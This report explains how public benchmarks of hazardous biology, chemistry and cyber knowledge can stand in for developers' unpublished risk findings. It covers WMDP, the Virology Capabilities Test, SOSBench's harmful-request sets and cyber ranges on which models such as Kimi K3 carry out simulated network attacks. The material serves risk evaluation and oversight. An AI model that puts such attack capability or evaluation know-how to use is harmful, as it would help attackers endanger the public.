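# Using public tests of hazardous knowledge to judge AI models whose developers published no risk findings

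## Danger thresholds and the developers who publish no finding

Several of the companies that build large AI models test them before release to see whether they could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, or break into computer systems. They judge the results against their safety frameworks, which are public documents that set out in advance which levels of ability the companies regard as dangerous. Each of these levels is a threshold, and the framework calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. A threshold determination is the developer's stated finding on whether a model has reached a threshold. Developers normally publish it in the model report, which describes the model and its tests and is often called a "system card" or "model card".

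Other developers release highly capable models without publishing such a finding. A government office, researcher or business customer who wants to know how dangerous one of these models is must rely on public tests, meaning tests with an openly described method that outsiders can run. Whether those tests can substitute for a finding depends on what goes into one and on what exactly the developer has left out.

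### How a developer reaches a determination

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, lists twelve companies that have published a safety framework, and nine of them define capability thresholds. OpenAI's process is easy to follow because its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out each step.

OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of how a particular kind of attacker could use AI to cause severe harm. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks an area closely only if the path to harm is plausible and measurable, the harm is severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy, and nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. Three areas met these conditions in April 2025: biology and chemistry, cyberattacks,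 and AI that improves itself. For each, OpenAI set a "High" threshold and a more serious "Critical" one.

Every model within the framework's scope then goes through automated evaluations. For each evaluation, OpenAI sets in advance a score that signals the model may have crossed a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the strongest settings and the best supporting software, because a determined attacker would also try to get the most out of it. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

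If the automated scores leave doubt, specialists investigate further, for example by attacking the model, giving their opinion, or running laboratory studies. The results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. It bases its finding on all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. It also recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. OpenAI may release a model that has reached the High threshold only if it judges that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

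OpenAI published an interim finding on one recent model before it finished its determination. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. Four weeks later it released the model with a finished determination. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cyber.

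Developers sometimes cannot determine whether a model has passed a danger threshold. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Claude Opus 4.7 passed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic kept the matching protections in place. James Zhang, who surveyed the frameworks for a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes a similar admission about the previous model in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Anthropic warned that a developer might soon find it "difficult or impossible" to rule out that a model had passed the next threshold up. Anthropic has versions of its models without the usual refusals and specialists to probe them, so an outsider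 with a few public scores should not expect to be more certain.

### Uplift, novices and experts

OpenAI's High level is the biological threshold that matters most for current models. A model reaches it by giving "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance", enough for them to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compares what that person can do with the model to what they could do with the tools available in 2021. Amazon's cyber threshold is also based on a type of person, "a moderately skilled actor". Zhang's extract gives the example of someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations.

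Wording like this concerns uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than with the internet and other existing tools alone. Uplift depends on both the person and the model. A clear explanation of a standard laboratory technique may help a novice a great deal but give no help to a virologist who has used it for ten years. The virologist would gain uplift only from something new.

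Developers therefore tend to set a lower threshold for models that help novices make known weapons and a higher one for models that help experts make new ones. OpenAI's Critical level in biology covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or one that can carry out the whole production cycle through connected equipment without human involvement. In the April 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, which Zhang examined, the lower threshold concerned people with basic technical backgrounds and the higher one concerned, for example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A model can cross the lower threshold without reaching the higher one. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5, which came out before Astra, High in biology and chemistry but below Critical.

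Cyber fits the pattern less well, because OpenAI's High threshold there names no kind of person. A model meets it by removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target. At the Critical level, the model works without human intervention, so the idea of uplifting a person hardly applies. An evaluator can therefore test a model's cyber ability by having it attack a simulated network and checking whether it gets in, but can't measure a novice's progress towards a weapon by questioning the model alone.

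None of these thresholds is a test score, although METR found that Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the coding start-up Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks in their frameworks. Most other developers use judgement to decide whether a score meets a threshold, and the wording of the thresholds leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Zhang finds that many frameworks do not define the difference between a medium-skilled attacker and a low-skilled one, or what makes a group "well-resourced". The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute also complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative. Somebody who learns that a model scored 60% on a virology test therefore cannot look up whether that score amounts to meaningful help for a novice.

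Developers also revise their frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that an earlier revision turned some of Anthropic's promises into recommendations for the whole industry, but still committed the company to a minimum set of protections at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. OpenAI plans changes as well, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A determination therefore applies to one model under one version of one company's rules, and anyone who compares another company's model against it needs to know which version.

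### Three things "withheld" can mean

A developer with no published finding may have run no tests, run tests but kept the results private, or published scores without a conclusion. These cases call for different responses from outsiders, but commentators easily confuse them.

A company that tests nothing has little reason to say so, so the clearest examples of missing tests are gaps in the testing of companies that disclose a lot. In its Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic had run neither internal nor external evaluations for chemical risk on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although it had tested the model's biology at length. The gap is visible only because Anthropic described its other tests. For DeepSeek's V4, the Future of Life Institute lists only "Not Mentioned" under both biology and cyber. The entry would be the same whether DeepSeek had tested nothing or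 had tested everything without disclosing it, so it isn't evidence that the company skipped the tests.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, put its GLM-5 model through a final round of safety evaluations and released the same version it had tested, but gave no details on biology or chemistry. Similarly, Meta stated in 2025 that it had run expert-designed tests of whether Llama 4 could make attackers more capable, but it did not describe the tests' scope or method or assign a risk level.

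One argument for some secrecy is that a detailed account of a biological weapons test could teach an attacker something. Zhang accepts this but points out, citing Ho and Berg (2025), that secrecy also makes it hard to check a test's quality or compare companies' results. The argument for secrecy is much stronger for questions and answers than for a one-line verdict. OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish verdicts while withholding test material.

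xAI has published scores without a determination. Its report on Grok 4.1 gives results for biological knowledge, faulty laboratory protocols, scientific papers, genetic cloning and chemistry, along with two cyber tests. A reader can learn that the model performs much like Grok 4 in biology, and well below human professionals in cyber. As the Future of Life Institute notes, xAI assigns no risk tier, and the same was true of the Grok 4 model card. This leaves outsiders in a better position than silence does, since they can at least set xAI's numbers beside those of a model whose developer did state a finding. With GLM-5 they know only that Z.ai holds results, which a regulator could ask to see. With DeepSeek V4, an outsider's own test may be the first evidence anyone has.

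### The record in 2026

The Future of Life Institute looked at one leading model from each company, using evidence it collected up to 3 June 2026. The companies differed widely.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Cannot confidently exclude the known-weapons threshold; below the novel-weapons threshold | Scores and a risk summary; no formal threshold in its policy |
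| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical | High, below Critical |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the first threshold and below the earlier "alert" level | Past the alert level, below the first threshold |
| Meta, Muse Spark | High before safeguards, moderate or lower with them | Moderate |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Scores, no risk tier | Scores, no risk tier |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Safety tests, no details | One score, outside any risk assessment |
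| DeepSeek, V4 | No disclosure | No disclosure |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No disclosure | No disclosure |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No disclosure | No disclosure |

Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no published safety framework, and all four received an F for risk assessment. Without a framework, a company has no public threshold to measure a model against, so it is slightly generous to say these four are "withholding a determination." xAI has a framework but has stated no finding for Grok 4.1. The panel gave xAI a D−, and gave even the most open companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, only a C+.

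Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is not among the nine. It is also not among the twelve companies that METR counted as having a framework in December 2025, or the same twelve in Zhang's survey of April 2026. This shows only that Moonshot lacks a framework, and a developer can publish test results without one.

Nationality explains part of the pattern. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced models, and suggests that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because they look to regulators for direction. But Mistral, a French company, disclosed no more than DeepSeek. A company's disclosure can also change. Meta gave no method or classification for Llama 4, but within about a year it published a long report on Muse Spark that stated a risk level in both areas. DeepSeek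 and Alibaba Cloud had no disclosure in either the Winter 2025 edition or the summer one.

A company with a low grade for disclosure may still have tested its models carefully. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public documents and concedes that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also cannot verify what companies report about themselves. It sent every company a questionnaire, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return it, so the grades of the least documented companies are the least likely to be corrected.

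The lack of a published finding matters more when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, run it and modify it. A company that offers a model only through its own service can add safeguards later or switch the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can do neither, and a malicious user can train the model to stop refusing requests. Zhang observes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not said what kind of attacker they worry about, although they are the most exposed after release.

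### What the rules make public

California's Senate Bill 53 goes furthest in requiring publication. According to METR, large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute lists matching provisions in New York and Illinois. These summaries can still leave out the questions, the individual scores and most of the reasoning.

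The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to run state-of-the-art evaluations and to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. That is close to a duty to reach a finding, but the full account goes to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. The US federal testing framework is also voluntary, so it gives the public no right to the results. CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, examined GPT-5.5, and OpenAI mentioned the work in its model report.

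Outsiders, including competitors, can still test these models themselves. In August 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI ran it and several rivals on questions about laboratory troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. Zhang reports that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, whose developers had published no framework, performed comparably to OpenAI's model, and that the best models in the comparison came within five percentage points of the estimated score of human experts. However, these tests measured answers to written questions, whereas the threshold concerns what a novice could achieve with the model's help.

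## What the public biology and chemistry tests ask

Most public evidence of what a model knows about dangerous biology or chemistry comes from six sets of written questions. Some resemble a university exam. In others, the model must explain why an experiment failed, which is closer to the help a novice would need in a laboratory. None of the six was originally designed to show whether a model had crossed a developer's threshold.

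| Test | Original purpose | Form of answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Measure hazardous knowledge and its removal from models | One of four options | Open |
| ChemBench, toxicity and safety part | Measure knowledge of chemistry | Mostly multiple choice | Open |
| LAB-Bench | Measure help with biology research | Multiple choice | Mostly open |
| BioLP-bench | Measure understanding of laboratory protocols | Free text, graded by a model | Open |
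| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Measure practical virology troubleshooting | Every correct statement, or free text | Restricted |
| SOSBench | Measure whether models turn down dangerous requests | Free text, judged by a model | Open |

### Recall: WMDP and ChemBench

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and technical consultants wrote the test for more than $200,000. The team included people from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Scale AI, a data company; and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics.

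Li and colleagues designed WMDP for two uses. The first was to give other researchers a common measure of hazardous knowledge, since developers kept their own evaluations private. The second was to test "unlearning", which is extra training that removes one body of knowledge from a model and leaves the rest alone. Much of the paper is about unlearning. A good method should lower a model's WMDP score towards the 25% expected from blind guessing and barely change its scores on other tests. The method that Li and colleagues developed lowered the score of Zephyr, a small open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions. Zephyr's score on MMLU, a general academic exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

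A test for unlearning has to cover a field broadly so that researchers can see whether a model has lost the knowledge. It doesn't need a pass mark or questions hard enough to distinguish a brilliant assistant from a competent one, and WMDP has neither.

The writers chose topics by listing the stages of an attack, such as planning, building and testing in biology. They couldn't publish the most dangerous facts, so they asked about knowledge that comes before those facts, is closely related to them or forms one component of them. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. For biology and chemistry, two more specialists judged whether each question was too sensitive to release, and lawyers helped check the set against US export controls. A harmless question in the same style would be which of four laboratory techniques measures the amount of virus in a sample.

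Because of this filtering, scores on the published questions might not predict scores on the sensitive ones. Li and colleagues checked this using 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. They tested Zephyr and a larger model, Yi-34B, on both sets, before and after unlearning. Each model scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones. This is fair evidence that the public questions work as a proxy, but it covers only biology and two models that are weak by today's standards.

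The number of questions depends on the version. An early version of the paper lists 4,157, including those on cyber attack. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces a newer test of scientific misuse, lists 3,668 in its comparison of tests. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions. Amazon's model got 84% of the biology questions and 66% of the chemistry questions right.

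Evaluators usually show the model a WMDP question with its four options and take the letter from A to D that it gives the highest probability as its answer. Because the model doesn't write a response, it can't refuse or reason before answering. The lack of reasoning probably lowers some recent models' scores by a few points. Scores obtained by letting a model reason first are not strictly comparable with these.

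Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the letter-probability method on the chemistry questions. It compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and others. Scores ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%, the score of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and Beam scored 62.4%. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third with 77%, only about five questions behind GLM-5.3, so the order at the top means little.

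ChemBench also tests recall. Academic chemists wrote it as a broad exam for comparing language models with human chemists, and risk evaluators borrow the part on toxicity and safety. A typical harmless question would ask which hazard label belongs on a bottle of flammable solvent. The score is the share of correct answers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a technical report on many models' results in public risk tests, includes this part of ChemBench among its chemistry tests but gives no expert baseline for it. Even with a baseline, a high score would be hard to interpret as a danger sign, because students need the same knowledge to avoid accidents.

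### Correcting for guesses

Somebody who knows no chemistry at all will get about a quarter of the WMDP questions right. To allow for this, suppose that a test-taker knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest. With *k* options per question, the expected accuracy is

accuracy = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*

and solving for *p* gives the standard correction for guessing:

*p* = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

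Correcting for guessing on four-option questions lowers GLM-5.3's score from 78.2% to (0.782 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 71%, and Beam's from 62.4% to about 50%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives an expert baseline of 43.3% for WMDP chemistry, which drops to (0.433 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 24%. The correction therefore raises the best open-weight model's score from 1.8 times the experts' score to almost three times.

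The correction never changes how models rank on a single test. It matters when comparing a score with an expert baseline, as here, or with a score from a test that has a different number of answer options.

The formula also assumes that people who don't know an answer guess blindly, but few do. Someone who can always rule out two of the four options and then guesses between the other two will score 50% on average. The formula turns that into 33%, although this person was not sure of a single answer. The corrected figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on firm knowledge. Questions whose wording gives the answer away make the problem worse.

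The 408 questions run from synthesis to purchasing, purification and analysis, and few chemists work in all of these areas. A model trained on a large part of the written record has an advantage on any test this broad, so the comparison with experts doesn't show that GLM-5.3 knows three times as much chemistry as a chemist. The expert baseline is still useful for checking loose descriptions of a model's knowledge. Reflection AI describes Beam's knowledge on this test as "limited", but Beam scored 62.4%, which is 19 points above the expert figure.

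### Laboratory work: LAB-Bench and BioLP-bench

FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, created LAB-Bench to find out how useful models would be to working biologists. The test covers reasoning about the literature, understanding protocols, handling DNA and protein sequences, and reading figures, according to *K-Bench* (2026), a paper presenting a test built from scientists' real requests to AI agents. Anyone can run the public questions from FutureHouse's online repository. The questions are multiple choice, and the basic score is the share a model gets right.

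Evaluators who are interested in risk usually pick out three parts:

- **SeqQA** is about sequences. A harmless question would give a stretch of DNA and ask how many pieces a particular cutting enzyme would leave.
- **Cloning Scenarios** describes a longer job, such as moving the gene for a fluorescent protein into a ring of bacterial DNA, and asks about the result of several steps together.
- **ProtocolQA** gives a written laboratory procedure and asks how to put right a mistake in it.

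*BioAlchemy* (2026) describes training data for improving models' scientific reasoning and uses the same three parts to test whether the data works. A higher score was the aim there, but a risk evaluator would treat it as a reason for concern. That concern assumes that skill with ordinary procedures carries over to dangerous ones, because the questions themselves cover ordinary molecular biology.

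ProtocolQA is the closest of the three to troubleshooting. According to Krishna and colleagues, who used 108 of its questions, FutureHouse took published protocols and planted one error in each, serious enough to ruin the experiment or sharply cut its output. The model has to choose the correction that would make the protocol work.

Amazon's results show why it helps to test more than recall. Nova Premier beat the company's previous model, Nova Pro, by only two points on WMDP biology and three on WMDP chemistry, but by 14 points on ProtocolQA (48% against 34%). On the WMDP scores alone, the two models would have looked nearly equal.

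ProtocolQA still helps the model considerably by listing the right correction among the answer options, which a person with a failed experiment wouldn't have. *LABBench2* (2026), which presents a successor to FutureHouse's questions, reports that models' accuracy was 26% to 46% lower on the new version than on the corresponding parts of the old one. The new version requires models to answer in their own words, but it also sets the tasks in more realistic contexts, some of which require the model to find or open files, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing options alone.

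BioLP-bench, which Ivanov published in 2024, also has no multiple-choice options. The model reads a protocol to which Ivanov has added one mistake that would make the experiment fail and other changes that make no difference. It has to identify the fatal mistake. For example, a protocol for copying DNA might give the wrong temperature for one step and specify a different brand of tube. Another language model grades the answer.

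There are 800 such samples, but they come from only 11 protocols, with techniques that include copying DNA, sequencing it and infecting cells with a virus. The test therefore covers a narrower range of lab work than its size suggests. A model that happened to know a few of the protocols very well would gain on dozens of questions at once.

Scores on BioLP-bench are much lower than on WMDP. Krishna and colleagues report 23% for Nova Premier and 10% for Nova Pro. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results for four open-weight models, from 12.5% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder to 25.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, each with a margin of about three points. A score of 25% is a real achievement on BioLP-bench because a model could almost never find the planted error by luck, whereas it would get 25% on WMDP by picking letters at random. However, the grader introduces some error,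 since it may accept a vague answer or reject a correct one in unfamiliar words.

### Troubleshooting: the Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, which had both worked on WMDP, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure tacit knowledge, which exams miss. Much of an experiment's success depends on this knowledge, and virologists learn it more from colleagues than from books. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team tried to put it into questions.

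The team recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average. Of these, 68 submitted more than 500 questions based on problems they had met in their own laboratories. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, with both sides anonymous. The team then gave the questions to non-experts with a web search and dropped those the non-experts could answer. That left 322 questions, of which 221 include an image. A harmless question of this type would show a photograph of cultured cells that should have formed an even layer but have come away from the dish in patches, and ask which explanations fit.

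All the methods in the test have everyday uses in research. SecureBio chose ones that could also be used to cause harm, along with closely related methods, and left out general molecular biology and a small amount of material it judged too hazardous. It does not publish the questions, so they are less likely to be in a model's training data, but it shares them with developers who want to run the test.

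For the expert baseline, virologists answered questions matched to the areas they had named as their strongest, and averaged 22.1%. In these first results, from 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered, and o3 outscored 94% of them. An older model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from February 2024, had already beaten the median expert.

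It seems odd that specialists should get barely a fifth of the questions right in their own fields, and the scoring rule is a large part of the reason. In its multiple-choice form, each question lists between four and ten statements, of which several may be true. The test-taker has to select every true statement and no false one. If *S*ᵢ is the set of true statements in question *i*, and *Ŝ*ᵢ is the set that the test-taker selects, then over *N* questions

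accuracy = (1/*N*) × Σ **1**[*Ŝ*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ]

where **1**[…] is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 if they do not. Someone who gets nine statements out of ten right receives nothing for that question.

Blind guessing rarely succeeds under this rule. With *n* statements there are 2ⁿ − 1 ways to select at least one, which is 15 ways for four statements and 1,023 for ten, so a random guess is right at most about 7% of the time, compared with 25% on WMDP.

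The larger effect is on people who know most of the answer. Suppose every question had five statements and a virologist had a 74% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. She would get all five right on about 22% of the questions (0.74⁵). A model with an 85% chance on each statement would score about 44% (0.85⁵). These figures are close to the actual scores of the experts and o3. The example is only a rough guide, because the real questions vary in length and mistakes on the same question tend to occur together. But it shows that someone who scores 22% may still know a good deal, and that a model with twice that score may not know twice as much.

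VCT and WMDP percentages are not directly comparable because VCT gives no credit for nearly correct answers. A model that scores 52% on VCT and 78% on WMDP chemistry is not necessarily weaker in virology than in chemistry. Correcting the WMDP score for guessing removes the credit for lucky answers but does not account for VCT's stricter scoring. It is safer to compare a model with experts who took the same test under the same scoring rule.

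SecureBio offers another explanation for the low expert scores. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and individual virologists were worse than expected at predicting that agreement. Models are trained on work from across the field and may be good at reproducing its consensus. The team also noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it isn't clear that the key was right each time. VCT is therefore best understood as a measure of how often a model gives the advice that a small panel of specialists would give. Such advice is still valuable to someone who has no specialists to ask.

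Scores have risen since. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filter on biological content switched off. The model scored 52.0%, the highest result SecureBio had recorded on the full test, and beat every expert who had taken it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model that had beaten every expert.

SecureBio's revised version of the test, VCT-V2, was released in July 2026 and has 279 questions, 107 of which need no image. Reflection AI ran those 107 on 13 open-weight models, against an expert baseline of 21.1%. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored highest, at 56.4%, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro and Beam at 52% and Kimi K3 at 50.5%. GLM-5.2's score isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's lower one, because GPT-5.5 answered different questions and also had to interpret images. Models from several developers who disclosed little or nothing about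 biological risk now score more than twice as high as virologists on text questions.

An outsider can avoid some of these mismatches by using SecureBio's public dashboard of scores for models from nine companies, because SecureBio runs every model with the same settings.

SecureBio has extended the same design to other subjects. Its Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on routine laboratory methods, and its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially open to misuse. Both use the all-or-nothing rule. A fourth test, World-Class Biology, has 96 questions that require very rare knowledge, and graders mark the free-text answers against a list of points that must or must not appear. Beam beat the expert reference score on all three of these tests, scoring 61% against the experts' 31% on the pathogen questions.

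### Why chemistry has less

Chemistry has no equivalent of this set. For biology, Reflection AI reports using SecureBio's four question sets, two design tasks that a model carries out on a computer, a test of refusals, and a small trial with human participants. For chemistry, it gives results only for WMDP's 408 questions, although it also refers to an outside evaluation.

Many large public chemistry tests measure whether a model behaves safely, not what it knows. Evaluators need to read SOSBench with the most care. In *SoSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) present 3,000 requests that a model should refuse, 500 of them in chemistry. They put terms from official hazard lists into templates for harmful requests, then had a language model rewrite the results in more varied ways. They kept a request only if it could draw a harmful answer from at least one of three small models.

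Many of the requests use technical names, to test whether the model recognises a substance that it would refuse to discuss under its common name. A harmless equivalent would be a request for a sherbet recipe that gives baking soda as its chemical formula. GPT-5 judges each response, and the score is the percentage of responses that violate a safety policy. On the chemistry requests, GPT-5 itself scored 12.2% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.4%.

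SOSBench has no expert baseline because its requests have no correct answers. A high score means that the model was willing to respond, whether or not the response would have worked. Low scores usually reflect refusals, since Jiang and colleagues found that most of the harmless responses came from successful safety training and a few from a lack of scientific knowledge. SOSBench scores therefore provide very little evidence of whether a model has the knowledge that a threshold describes, and for an open-weight model they measure a safeguard that users can remove. The chemistry requests concern explosives and not toxic weapons, because the starting terms came from ratings of flammability and instability.

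*ChemSafetyBench* (2024) likewise assesses how safely models handle chemical information. It has more than 30,000 entries, but that does not make it a strong test of hazardous knowledge, because researchers can generate thousands of requests from a list of substances and a set of templates. SecureBio, by contrast, needed 68 virologists to end up with 322 questions.

The imbalance probably exists partly because pathogens, unlike chemicals, can spread from person to person, so people who worry about the largest disasters have put their effort into biology. SecureBio exists to prevent pandemics, and even the biology part of WMDP concentrates on agents that can spread.

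Chemistry is also harder to test with written questions. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to obtain materials, work outside a regulated laboratory and move the product without attracting attention. A question about reaction chemistry covers little of this, and a realistic question about the rest might be too dangerous to release. They also found that questions on the same chemical topic could differ widely in hazard, so they collected questions close to the limit of what they could safely publish.

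The WMDP Benchmark describes removing biology and cyber knowledge from models, but not chemistry, because it was unclear whether the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability. If hazardous and ordinary chemistry knowledge are that hard to separate inside a model, they are probably hard to separate in its test score too, so a high score on WMDP chemistry may largely reflect general ability in chemistry.

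Better chemistry tests are possible. *K-Bench* mentions ChemReason-Bench, a 2026 test of experimental chemistry that is roughly equivalent to the protocol tests in biology. Reflection AI does not report a result on it for Beam. A troubleshooting test with questions from practising chemists, matched expert baselines and restricted access would be a closer counterpart to VCT.

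## Cyber tests, from knowledge questions to simulated attacks

Cyber tests can measure ability more directly than written biology tests, which substitute for watching somebody work in a laboratory. A cyberattack is digital, so a model can attempt one on a copy of real software or a simulated network. A computer can usually check the result, such as whether the model reached a protected file, without a person having to decide whether an answer in unfamiliar words deserves credit.

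The simplest cyber tests are multiple-choice exams, and the most realistic have a model attack a whole network over dozens of steps. A model can do well on one kind and badly on another, so a cyber score means little unless the reader knows what kind of test produced it.

### Four kinds of test

WMDP-Cyber is the largest part of WMDP, with 1,987 questions in the later version, and has the same format as the biology part. A harmless example would be a question about which standard command lists the devices on an office network. The model picks a lettered answer without running the command. A high score therefore shows that the model has learned a lot about computer security from text, most of which defenders also need to know.

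Cybench, which researchers at Stanford University released in 2024, gives a model 40 hacking puzzles to solve by running commands, reading the output and trying again. The puzzles come from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams of security specialists race to find secret text hidden in a deliberately flawed program or file. Competition records show how long the fastest team took on each puzzle, from two minutes to almost 25 hours, so Cybench has a scale of difficulty that WMDP lacks.

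The puzzles still leave out much of a real attack. Each one is guaranteed to have a solution, everything the model needs is in one place, and nobody is trying to stop it. Competitors also often post their solutions online, so those solutions may be in a model's training data.

The puzzles may be too hard in one respect. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that real attacks are much simpler than most capture-the-flag challenges, because criminals want easy money and can still get it by exploiting flaws that are years old. If so, a model that fails difficult puzzles could still help an ordinary criminal. A low Cybench score is not evidence that a model is harmless, although developers' thresholds concern much larger attacks than most criminals attempt.

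Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The evaluator gives the model a vulnerability, and the test records how far the model gets towards a working exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The lowest stages involve reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The highest is "arbitrary code execution", at which an attacker can make the target run any code.

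ExploitBench gives the model the vulnerability, so it does not measure whether the model could have found the flaw by itself. It also does not measure what the model would do after breaking in, and it covers only one piece of software. A model that is good at attacking a browser may be worse at attacking an industrial control system.

Cyber ranges cover the later part of an attack. A range is a simulated network with weaknesses that its designers have arranged into a chain. "The Last Ones", a range used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and then has to plan, remember what it has found and recover from its mistakes over a very long session.

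The Last Ones has no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. In a real company, someone might notice a clumsy attack and stop it at the third step. The range also can't show whether a model can work quietly, since the model has no reason to try.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, four days before that deadline, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gave outsiders a government finding on the model.

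The two institutes ran K3 on ExploitBench and The Last Ones and compared it with leading American models and with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in cyber as of June. They switched off the American models' system-level safeguards so that refusals would not hide those models' abilities. They did not need to do this for K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results therefore mostly reflect differences in ability.

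| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full control of the target | 0 of 41 tasks | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 tasks |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | None reported | 1 of 10 | Up to 7 of 10 |

The American average of 76% comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. GLM-5.2's zero comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The other figures come from the institutes themselves.

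K3 never gained full control of a target in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in about half. K3's score of 32%, a little over two-fifths of the American average, understates this gap because all of its credit came from earlier stages. With so few tasks, a model with a true success rate of 7% would still fail all of them about one time in twenty, but even that rate would be far below the American one.

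The range results are less reassuring. K3 completed about half of the 32 steps on average, although TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the steps involve unequal amounts of work. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed the whole attack. AISI and CAISI concluded that it could autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

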